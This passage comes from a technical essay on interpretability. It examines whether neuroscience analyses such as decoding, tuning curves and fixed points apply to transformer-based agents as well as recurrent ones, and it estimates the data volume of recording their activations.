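where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not depend on distance at all. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

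Kepler predicted orbits from their shape before Newton's work, so the original task did not require the model to represent forces. Decoding a planet's position from the model also would not have shown that it had learned Newton's law.

In another experiment, closer to navigation, an agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and cannot move past either end. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict its moves, and every network's top prediction was always a legal move. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. A network that extrapolates from the agent's position should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and a long short-term memory network scored 0.78. The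 transformer also did worse than the other recurrent designs.

Vafa and colleagues found signs that the networks instead grouped positions that allow the same next moves. On the line, this would put the three middle positions into one group. Similarly, in the board game Othello, networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but got the set of legal moves right. If decoders can recover several such descriptions of the state from the same activations, their success cannot show which one the model uses.

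The test is also limited, because it measures how a model learns something new. A transformer could compute an agent's location correctly for its original task and still fail to build on that computation during further training. The low scores therefore don't contradict a successful decoder's result, but they weaken the case that a decodable location means the model has a general-purpose map.

### A microprocessor as a test case

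Nobody knows the full answer that a method is supposed to find in a brain or a language model. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They simulated the chip while it started up three video games, which gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

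Some transistors appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably arose because the transistors' activity and the pixel's brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

They also summarised the whole chip's activity with six components and compared these with 25 known signals. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information. Similarly, an experimenter could correctly decode elapsed time from an agent and learn little about how it navigates.

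Causal tests did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, but these perform simple operations like addition, which that game happened to need at that point. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

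Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, and that starting up three games covers a narrow range of behaviour. ForageWorld is a more favourable case because its agents behave in varied ways over long episodes and plausibly need the decoded variable, location.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the microprocessor study in support of their own approach, which analyses behaviour together with neural activity. They argue that trained agents are not too complex for neuroscience methods, because the brain is probably at least as complex. They also argue that if the methods fail on an agent whose activity and behaviour researchers can record completely, the methods will be of limited use on brains. This is a good reason to try the methods on artificial networks, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. Jonas and Kording reasoned similarly about the microprocessor,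 and the methods largely failed on it.

The argument is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent agents, because a transformer keeps an exact, growing record of its past activity that it can consult at any moment, and a brain does not. If a decoder fails because a transformer looks up the past only when needed, that failure is weak evidence of how well the decoder would work on a brain.

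## Do single-unit and dynamical analyses carry over?

A decoder predicts location from the activity of many units at once. Neuroscientists also study how a single cell's activity depends on location, and how the activity of a whole network moves from one state to the next. Both analyses depend on the network's architecture more than decoding does.

### Tuning curves and gated units

To describe a single unit $j$, an experimenter fits a function that predicts its activity from the agent's location $p_t$:

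$$h_{t,j} \approx g_j(p_t)$$

The function $g_j$ is the unit's tuning curve. For a place cell in the hippocampus, it is close to zero except around one place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list "encoding profiles of task variables" and decoding among the methods for finding out what an agent's network represents.

A unit's tuning curve is informative only if the unit is a real part of the network and not just an arbitrary coordinate for describing its state. In a gated recurrent network, the gates help make the units real parts in this sense. Suppose that at some step one unit keeps its old value $h_1$ while another discards its old value $h_2$. We could describe the same state with two mixed units, $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$. To keep $h_1$ and discard $h_2$, the new $u$ would have to contain half of the old $u$ minus half of the old $v$. A gate can't do this,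 because it only scales its own unit's old value. Each unit's proposed new value also passes through a nonlinear function separately. In general, then, we can renumber the units or flip their signs, but no choice of weights makes the mixed units behave like the original ones.

A single unit in the ForageWorld agent may still respond to a confusing mixture of location, hunger and predators, but its tuning curve at least describes a unit of the network's computation.

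### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer has no gates. The attention and feedforward blocks read from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and add their results to it after multiplying by another matrix. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that this leaves the choice of axes open. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix (or, more generally, any orthogonal matrix), so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace every vector $x$ in the stream by $Qx$, every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, and every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. Each block then receives exactly what it received before,

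$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top (Qx) = W_{\text{in}}x$$

and adds a rotated version of its old output to a stream that is already rotated. With the same change to the embedding and the final output matrix, the model gives the same probabilities for every prompt.

The rescaling step before each block could spoil this. Many recent models use a version that divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. GPT-2 uses an older version that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction, along with any learned scaling of individual entries, into the neighbouring matrices.

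Engineers already apply rotations to real models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with individual units, then delete those units. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on their test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large activations, so the model can run with 4 bits per number.

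Rotating the activations has little effect on linear decoding. If $f(h) = Ah + b$ worked on the original activations, the decoder with weights $AQ^\top$ and the same bias makes identical predictions from the rotated activations $Qh$, because $AQ^\top Qh = Ah$. The ridge penalty doesn't change either, since rotating the weights preserves the sum of their squares. An experimenter who fits a new ridge decoder to the rotated model will therefore get the same accuracy. The match is no longer exact if the experimenter first rescales every unit to the same variance, because that step depends on the axes.

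Rotating the stream does change tuning curves, even though the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose that one unit of the stream equals the agent's distance east of its starting point and another equals its distance north. At 3 tiles east and 4 tiles north, their values are 3 and 4. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same two units have values of about 4.9 and 0.7. The first now increases towards the north-east and the second towards the north-west.

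The effect is more drastic for a unit that is active in only one place. A random rotation of a stream with 4,096 units spreads that unit's signal over all of them, with a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, on each. Every unit then carries a small part of the place signal, mixed with parts of thousands of other signals.

Single-unit analysis is safer in other parts of a transformer. The feedforward block applies a nonlinear function separately to each of its internal units (3,072 numbers per token in GPT-2 small). The rotation cancels before it reaches these units, so their tuning curves don't change. Attention weights don't change either.

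### Trained models favour some axes

Training can give the stream preferred axes even though it could use any. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated a report that certain units in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other unit. If the axes were arbitrary, large signals should be spread over many units. In their own model, with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 units, a typical layer had 20 to 60 units that sometimes took extreme values.

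They also used a more general measure called kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. If the axes had no special role, the values in one token's vector should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. In the trained model, kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same vectors at random.

The rescaling step did not cause the extreme values, since a model trained without the axis-dependent parts of that step had similar ones. The limited precision of computer arithmetic was probably not the cause either, since rotating a trained model hardly affected its error, and models with random rotations built in throughout training performed as well as the ordinary one. In one of these rotated models, all blocks worked in a shared set of axes that differed from the stream's, and the extreme values appeared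 in the blocks' axes instead of the stream's.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme units to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each change by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the axes used to describe the weights. An online follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation. A model with 12 million parameters developed the extreme units when trained with Adam, but not with a simpler form of gradient descent.

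*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the axes before training changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's solution only by rounding error. Swapping axes or flipping their signs did not affect Adam's solution. Rotation didn't make Adam's solutions consistently better or worse, so an axis can be favoured without being useful.

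Extreme values in a few per cent of units are weak grounds for fitting tuning curves to all of them. They show that some signals line up with the axes, but those signals may have nothing to do with location. An experimenter who finds units tuned to location in a residual stream can test whether the axes matter by rotating the recorded activations at random and repeating the analysis. If the stream encodes the agent's coordinates linearly, most rotated units will also have sloping tuning curves, so those slopes are no reason to single out the original units. If sharp, place-like tuning disappears after the rotation, the original axes matter. Experimenters can also look for meaningful directions first and then study their tuning, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they found features that each responded to a limited range of character counts.

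### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Tuning curves treat each moment separately. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a widely used way to study how a recurrent network's state changes over time. With the input $x$ held constant, they look for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = f(h^*, x)$$

To find them, an experimenter starts from hidden states that the network visited while doing its task and adjusts each one to minimise

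$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - f(h, x)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. If $q$ reaches zero, $h$ is a fixed point. If it gets close to zero, $h$ is a slow point, where the state changes only gradually.

Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves approximately like a linear one. Let $\delta_t$ be the small difference between the hidden state and $h^*$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state affects the next hidden state. Then

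$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \delta_{t+k} \approx J^k\,\delta_t$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ show how long a disturbance to the network lasts. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, the disturbance halves at every step. If the eigenvalue is just below 1, the disturbance fades slowly, much as a unit's old value does when its update gate stays close to 1. If the eigenvalue is 1, the disturbance persists indefinitely. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state spiral.

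One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had to remember three binary values, and it had a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applies the method to networks that judge whether reviews are positive or negative. These networks had a line of approximate fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the hidden state in opposite directions along this line, and it stayed roughly where they left it.

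The method has limits even in recurrent networks. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that a theorem guarantees the linear description is qualitatively right near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A perfect memory has such an eigenvalue, although this has rarely caused problems in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adds that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, and that a linear description holds only in a limited region around each fixed point.

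A foraging agent is also hard to analyse because its input changes with every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, deal with this by treating the agent and its environment as one system. They trained several kinds of recurrent agent on mazes and video games, and had each agent repeat the same task many times without clearing its hidden state. Once an agent had learned the task, its hidden state followed a closed loop, and soon returned to it after the researchers disturbed the state or moved the agent. Small differences between two runs shrank over time in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. Repeating one task encourages such loops, so an agent in a ForageWorld arena, where food runs out and predators appear, may not have them.

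### Why a transformer has no fixed points of this kind

All of these analyses rely on the network applying the same function $f$ at every step. The power $J^k$ describes $k$ steps near the fixed point only because each step applies the same $J$.

A transformer's layers have different weights, and a token passes through each layer once. If layer 5 happens to leave a vector unchanged, layer 6 may still change it. (Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, are an exception.)

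The weights stay the same from one generated token to the next, but the cache grows. A state with 1,001 rows cannot equal a state with 1,000, so the full state never returns to an earlier value. An experimenter could instead track just the vector at the newest token, which has a fixed size. But that vector doesn't determine the next one, because attention also reads the cache, so the same vector can occur twice in an episode and have different successors.

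Researchers who want to study a transformer as a dynamical system therefore need a substitute for time. Some use the sequence of layers, and others use the sequence of generated tokens.

### Layers as time

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. They recorded 4,096 units twice per layer, before attention and before the feedforward block, which gives a sequence of 64 vectors for each passage.

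The correlation between each unit's activity in one vector and the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. The cosine similarity of successive vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, also rose with depth. The researchers found this continuity surprising because the stream has no built-in axes.

Some of it follows directly from the architecture, since each block only adds something to the stream. Suppose the addition is at right angles to the existing vector and $r$ times as long. The cosine similarity before and after is then

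$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

For an addition one fifth as long as the stream, this gives 0.98, even if the addition is random. The same formula gives a unit's correlation across passages, if what the block adds to the unit varies independently of its existing value and $r$ is the standard deviation of the addition divided by that of the existing value. The correlation can therefore be 0.8 even when the additions vary three quarters as much as the unit itself. The stream's lack of built-in axes doesn't matter, because adding a small vector leaves most of the old one in place along any axes we choose.

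Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from one vector to the next. The units' paths in these plots circled an average of 10.74 times, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They described the paths as unstable periodic orbits.

Any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot. The point lies above the horizontal axis and has to move right while the value is rising, then lies below the axis and has to move left while it is falling, so the path tends to run clockwise. If we estimate the rate of change at each point from its two neighbours, a random walk of 63 independent, normally distributed steps makes about 11 turns on average, which is very close to the reported figure. A shuffle that keeps each value paired with its rate of change removes the turning, because the shuffled points no longer have to move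 in any particular direction. Comparing the data with this shuffle therefore can't rule out a random walk. A shorter conference version of the study, also from 2025, leaves out the claim about periodic orbits.

Other findings go beyond what addition alone would produce. The changes to the stream grew larger in the last third of the model, while successive vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. Either the stream must have grown faster than the changes to it, or the changes must have aligned more closely with the existing vector. Attention also changed the stream less than the feedforward block did.

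The most relevant test of a dynamical account was a perturbation experiment. The researchers reduced the stream to the two dimensions in which it varied most, replaced the activations at one layer with various points in this plane, and tracked how later layers moved them. Addition alone would carry the displacement forward unchanged, so a return to the normal path would mean the layers were correcting it. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream came back fairly close to its normal path, but changes at the first and last layers often left it far away. In Fernando and Guitchounts' conference version, however, the stream moved back after changes at the first layer and layer 7, but not after later ones. The evidence for self-correction is weak because the two versions agree on a recovery only at layer 7, and the longer one describes a test with a single short prompt.

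### Comparing trained and untrained models

Repeating the measurements on a model with random weights can show how much of this comes from the architecture. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They also studied Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. In each model, they calculated every layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the residual stream before the layer affects the stream after it.

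They measured how closely the directions that a layer amplifies most match before and after the layer, on a scale where 1 means that they coincide. In the last third or so of OLMo's layers, the average was 0.98 before training and 0.86 after. Late layers thus barely change the direction of signals even when they have learned nothing, which largely confirms that their continuity is built in. Training had more effect on the middle layers, where the average fell from 0.95 to 0.65.

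The effect of training was clearest in the product of all the layers' Jacobians, which shows how a small change at the first layer affects the last. The researchers summarised this product by its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change still has an appreciable effect. The effective rank was about 326 in untrained OLMo and 42 after training, an eightfold drop, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. In Llama, only about 7 of 4,096 directions remained.

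This calculation suits a transformer because it allows every layer to have a different matrix. The eigenvalues of a single layer are harder to interpret, because in a recurrent network eigenvalues describe what happens when the same step repeats many times, but a transformer applies each layer once. The paper reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues were complex and concludes that the layers rotate information at every depth. But a matrix of independent random numbers of the same size would have about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues would be complex too.

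An experiment in the same paper shows that the eigenvalues determine little. The researchers changed each layer's matrix so that it kept all its eigenvalues but lost the tendency of some directions to feed into others. The effective rank of the product in Llama rose from 7 to 45.

The researchers also grouped units of the stream whose activities were correlated, then compared units connected to many groups with those connected mainly to one. In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers amplified the well-connected units more, while no layer did in untrained OLMo. This is further evidence that training makes some axes special, though the differences were modest. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers amplified the well-connected units less.

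The main limitation for studying an agent's location is that the researchers calculated the Jacobians with only the last token present. They took that token's vector from a full passage but passed it through each layer without the cache, so the token could attend only to itself. A model that computes an agent's location from its earlier moves must draw on other tokens, and these Jacobians leave that step out.

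### Generated tokens as time

The other substitute is closer to what neuroscientists do with a brain. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) had the 24-layer GPT-2-medium generate 256 tokens at a time. At each token, they recorded 32 units from each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, then analysed the 128 series much as they would electrical recordings from a scalp.

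They combined two measures. The first, the Hurst exponent, shows whether fluctuations persist over time. It is 0.5 for a series with no lasting correlations and higher for a persistent one. The researchers gave the best score to values near 0.7, which are typical of recordings from people who are awake. The second measure concerns how well the units' slow waves, with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens, line up. If $\theta_j(t)$ is the phase of unit $j$'s wave at token $t$, their alignment is

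$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} e^{i\theta_j(t)}\right|$$

which is 1 when all the waves are in step and close to 0 when their phases are evenly spread. Metastability is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over time, and is high when the units keep falling in and out of step. Ugail and Howard standardised the two scores and averaged them into one index.

The experiment compared five conditions, with 15 runs each. Two conditions damaged the model's top four layers, either by removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each layer or by adding noise to the weights.

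| Condition | Average index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking for multi-step explanations | 0.411 | 0.077 |
| The same prompts, weights damaged by noise | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| The same prompts, attention heads removed | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| The same prompts, very random choice of tokens | −0.194 | 0.063 |
| Prompts asking for a repeated word or phrase | −0.575 | 0.098 |

The index was highest when the intact model wrote explanations. But of the four conditions compared with this one, only very random token choice gave a significantly lower index after correction for multiple tests.

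The published statistics are also inconsistent. The averages and standard errors in the table imply a test statistic of about 23 for a difference among the five conditions, but the paper reports 3.75. For explanations against repetition, they imply a $t$ value of about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, neither the significant result nor the lack of other significant results is strong evidence.

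Even with sound statistics, the index might reflect the text more than the model's internal dynamics. The residual stream at each token starts from that token's embedding, so a model that keeps repeating a word will have repetitive activity in its early layers. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the variety and predictability of the text differed between conditions. A simple check would be to calculate the index from the embeddings alone.

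The problem is clearest in the damage experiments. In a brain or a recurrent network, damage in one place can affect activity anywhere else a moment later. In GPT-2-medium, the damage was in layers 20 to 23 and the recordings came from layers 1 to 10, which process each token before the damaged layers do. The damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing which tokens the model generated. If the intact and damaged models had been given the same text, the recordings would have been identical.

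## How much data does dense recording produce?

The transformer studies described so far saved only a small part of what their models computed. Arghal and colleagues read three layers of GPT-OSS-20B at a few tokens per move, and Ugail and Howard kept 128 numbers per token. In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues saved everything the network carried forward. The closest equivalent in a transformer is saving the residual stream at every layer and token of an episode, perhaps with the attention weights.

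### The recurrent agent

At 4 bytes per number, which is standard 32-bit precision, the ForageWorld agent's hidden state takes 2,048 bytes per time step. The largest possible recording, at the limit of 100,000 steps, is

$$512 \times 4 \times 100{,}000 = 204{,}800{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 205 megabytes (MB). Gigabytes (GB), terabytes (TB) and petabytes (PB) are each 1,000 times larger than the unit before. Most recordings are smaller, because agents rarely survive to the limit. The thirty or so other variables in the log would add about 12 MB if each is a single number. Even a recording of the whole training run, with its 3 billion steps, would take only about 6.1 TB.

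Disk space was therefore not a problem in ForageWorld, but logging still took some effort. Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied only agents that share the same components, a limitation they attribute to the fact that recording both behaviour and network activity in full is "currently non-trivial" for other kinds of agent. They also couldn't log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, so they could not study in detail how agents use landmarks. These limitations concern software for reinforcement-learning agents, but an experimenter with a language-model agent would face similar software problems and far more data.

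### One vector per layer and token

Large models usually run with 2 bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 70B, with its 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, saving the residual stream once per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.31 MB for every token. That is 640 times as much as one step of the ForageWorld agent. A text of 100,000 tokens gives 131 GB, which still fits on an ordinary laptop's drive if the drive is large enough.

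However, an agent needs more than one token per step. Arghal and colleagues used one token per grid cell. At that rate, ForageWorld's view of 9 by 11 tiles would take 99 tokens, not counting the agent's levels and possessions or any written reasoning. If observation and reasoning together take 1,000 tokens per step, an episode of 100,000 steps has 100 million tokens, and its residual stream takes up 131 TB, 640,000 times the size of the recurrent agent's recording.

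This figure is sensitive to the assumed number of tokens per step and the assumed episode length. At 40 tokens per step, the same episode would take 5.2 TB. If the agent used 1,000 tokens per step but died after 5,000 steps, the recording would take 6.6 TB.

The longest episodes would also not fit into the model's context, the stretch of text it can attend to at once. Some models released in 2026 accept 1,048,576 tokens, which this agent would fill in about 1,050 steps. The software would then have to shorten the text. Suppose it drops the oldest half whenever the context is full and runs the model again on the rest. The remaining tokens can no longer attend to the dropped ones, so their vectors change, and a complete record has to include the new vectors too. The model then reprocesses one old token for each new one, which roughly doubles the recording to 262 TB.

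These figures count one vector per layer. Researchers who also want the output of each attention block and each feedforward block need about three times the space. Recording the feedforward blocks' internal units would add still more, since each block in GPT-2 small has four such units for every number in the residual stream vector.

### Larger models of 2026

One might expect a much larger model to produce much more data per token. Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Llama 3.1 70B. It was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, according to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers with a width of 7,168, so the residual stream takes

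$$93 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 1{,}333{,}248 \text{ bytes}$$

per token. This is less than 2% more than for Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of Kimi K3's parameters are in its experts, which are alternative feedforward networks. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. Adding experts adds weights but doesn't widen the residual stream, so it doesn't increase the data recorded from that stream per token. Recording the residual stream would produce 1.4 TB for a full context of 1,048,576 tokens and 133 TB for the 100-million-token episode.

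Using 2 bytes per number is an assumption. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 8-bit activations for Kimi K3, so 1 byte may be enough for some numbers.

Recent models also change the residual stream, which makes it less obvious what to save. In the transformers described so far, each layer receives the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. Kimi K3 instead weights those contributions by attention scores, as Raschka explains. An experimenter can save what each layer receives or what it contributes, but can't assume that each saved vector is the previous one plus a small addition.

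The Chinese company DeepSeek widened the stream. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the residual stream at one token is a table $X_l$ with several rows, each as wide as an ordinary residual stream. The update at layer $l$ is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $F_l$ is the attention or feedforward computation. $A_l$ mixes the rows into the single vector that $F_l$ reads, $C_l$ distributes the result over the rows, and $B_l$ mixes the old rows with one another. The larger version of the model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so one row takes 0.87 MB per token. With four rows, the number that Raschka gives for another 2026 model of this type, GLM-5.3-Flash, the total would be 3.5 MB.

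The experimenter could save only the mixture $A_l X_l$, which is no wider than an ordinary stream. But the rows of $X_l$ may contain information that one layer's mixture leaves out and a later layer uses. A decoder fitted to the mixture could fail to recover the agent's location at that layer even though the rows still contain it.

### Attention weights

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a token read from. They could help an experimenter tell whether a model looked up an old location or had already brought the information forward, but in a long text they take up far more space than the residual stream.

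In each attention head, the first token has one weight, the second has two, and the $n$-th has $n$. A text of $n$ tokens therefore has $n(n+1)/2$ weights per head, or about $n^2/2$. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, which makes 5,120 heads. For a single context of 100,000 tokens, the record takes

$$5{,}120 \times \frac{100{,}000^2}{2} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 51 \text{ TB}$$

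The residual stream for the same text takes 131 GB, about 1/390 as much. In the example with 1,000 tokens per step, the 51 TB would cover only 100 steps.

The 128th token's attention weights already take as much space as its residual stream, and each later token has more weights to store. Doubling the context to 200,000 tokens doubles the residual stream record to 262 GB but quadruples the attention record to 205 TB.

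Fast attention routines also make the weights harder to record, because they compute the weights in small blocks and discard each block after use. The full table never exists in memory, so to record it the experimenter has to use a slower routine or compute the weights a second time.

Models designed for very long texts have begun to avoid this quadratic growth. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers attend to the whole text, while the other 69 carry matrices of fixed size from token to token (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). The 24 layers have 96 heads each, so a full context would still produce 2.5 PB of attention weights.

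Raschka reports that a later version, K3.1 Pro, changed these 24 layers. A small learned component called an indexer now selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, and the layer attends only to those. If the number of heads is unchanged, the attention weights for a full context take at most 9.9 TB. After the first 2,048 tokens, each further token adds the same amount of data.

The smaller record leaves out why the model ignored the other tokens. To explain that, an experimenter would also need the indexer's scores, and the indexer has to score every earlier token before choosing among them. If it computes one score per layer for each pair of tokens, the scores for a full context add another 26 TB, and their size again grows with the square of the context length.

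DeepSeek's model merges old tokens before attending to them. According to SemiAnalysis, some layers combine every 4 tokens into one cache entry and attend to 1,024 selected entries, while others combine every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. Both kinds also attend separately to the most recent 128 tokens. If each kind makes up about half of the 61 layers, the attention weights for a full context take up about 44 TB. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads per layer would produce 8.6 PB.

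Merging also makes the record less informative. Suppose an agent uses 40 tokens per step and the experimenter wants to know whether it looked up its location from step 500. An entry that combines 128 tokens covers about three steps, so the weight on that entry can't show which of those steps mattered.

### What Gemma Scope stored

Researchers have already saved activations on this scale for a different purpose. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent an activation vector with a few features from a much larger set, and then to reconstruct the vector from them. The researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than the model's individual units.

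For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of these networks, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and saved about 20 pebibytes (about 22.5 PB) of activations. The paper compares this amount of data to a million copies of the English Wikipedia. The project used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study.

For Gemma 2 9B, the activations at one place in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens (a tebibyte is about 1.1 TB). The researchers recorded three places in each of the model's 42 layers: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feedforward block and the residual stream after it. That makes 126 recordings, or about 12 pebibytes. Gemma 2 2B brought this to about 17 pebibytes. The rest of the paper's total came from longer training runs, a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model and some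 spare data.

Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives about 1.7 MB per token for Gemma 2 9B. This is more than the 1.31 MB for Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters, because Lieberum and colleagues recorded from three places in each layer and stored each number in 4 bytes. The project's total was so large mainly because it covered billions of tokens.

The successor project stored about 110 PB, nearly five times as much, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which calls this "data" without specifying how much of it was activations. The technical paper of the same name, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes tools for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. As before, they recorded from three places per layer.

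Some of the new tools work on several layers at once. Training them requires the activations of all those layers for each token at the same time, so batch size grows in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues had to split these weights across many devices, and trained some of the multi-layer tools on only four layers. Decoding location from all of a transformer's layers together would increase batch size in the same way, though a linear decoder for two coordinates has far fewer weights.

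Gemma Scope's 20 pebibytes would hold about 170 of the 131-TB episodes. But the project is a poor guide to how much data a decoding study needs. A sparse autoencoder has to learn thousands of features, in some cases a million, without labels, whereas a location decoder learns two coordinates from labelled examples. Arghal and colleagues fitted their decoder for future moves on only 3,000 examples. Lieberum and colleagues also shuffled their activations in groups of about a million, which does no harm when each vector is a separate training example. In an agent's recording, every vector must stay matched to its time step so that researchers can tell where the agent was.

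A decoding study needs more than one episode, and Berg pooled 30 episodes. At ForageWorld's maximum length, 30 episodes would produce about 6.1 GB of data for the recurrent agent and 3.9 PB for the language model.

### Getting the data out of the accelerator

Large models run on accelerators, processors with their own fast but limited memory. As the model moves from one layer to the next, the program normally reuses the memory that held the earlier vectors. To record those vectors, the program has to keep them there or copy them elsewhere first.

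There often isn't enough GPU memory to keep all the recorded vectors. If Llama 3.1 70B reads a prompt of 100,000 tokens and the program keeps every layer's residual stream until the end, the vectors take 131 GB. The model's weights take about 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the recording would nearly double the memory required. The program therefore has to copy each layer's vectors to the host computer while the model is running, and the model pauses if the copying can't keep up.

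The data volume is a bigger problem when the model processes tokens faster. If one agent writes 50 tokens per second, its residual stream produces 66 MB per second, which an ordinary disk can handle. At that speed, the agent would need 23 days to write 100 million tokens, so recording would not slow it down.

Models process tokens much faster when they read text or serve many agents at once. A system produces 13 GB of residual stream per second if it reads 10,000 tokens per second or runs 200 agents in parallel at 50 tokens per second each. An experimenter who needs many episodes will want to run them in parallel, and then the speed of copying and writing the data can limit the experiment.

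Attention weights are much harder to save, even for a single slow agent. At the 100,000th token, the attention weights of Llama 3.1 70B take about 1 GB for that token alone. At 50 tokens per second, the program would have to write about 51 GB per second.

### Reading it back

The experimenter must also read the recording again to fit decoders. Lieberum and colleagues found that training one sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B required reading from disk at more than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 GB) per second. Each training step used 4,096 vectors of about 14 kilobytes each and, in one example, took 45 milliseconds on eight accelerator chips, which works out to about 1.2 gibibytes per second. For small autoencoders, moving the data from the host computer to the accelerators took longer than the training step itself.

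Sharing data between training jobs reduced the load. Jobs that needed data from the same place and layer took their batches from a shared server, which read each batch from disk once and held it in a buffer. Each place and layer had several servers, each reading its own part of the data. If a job fell behind, the servers could go through the data again and supply the batches it had missed.

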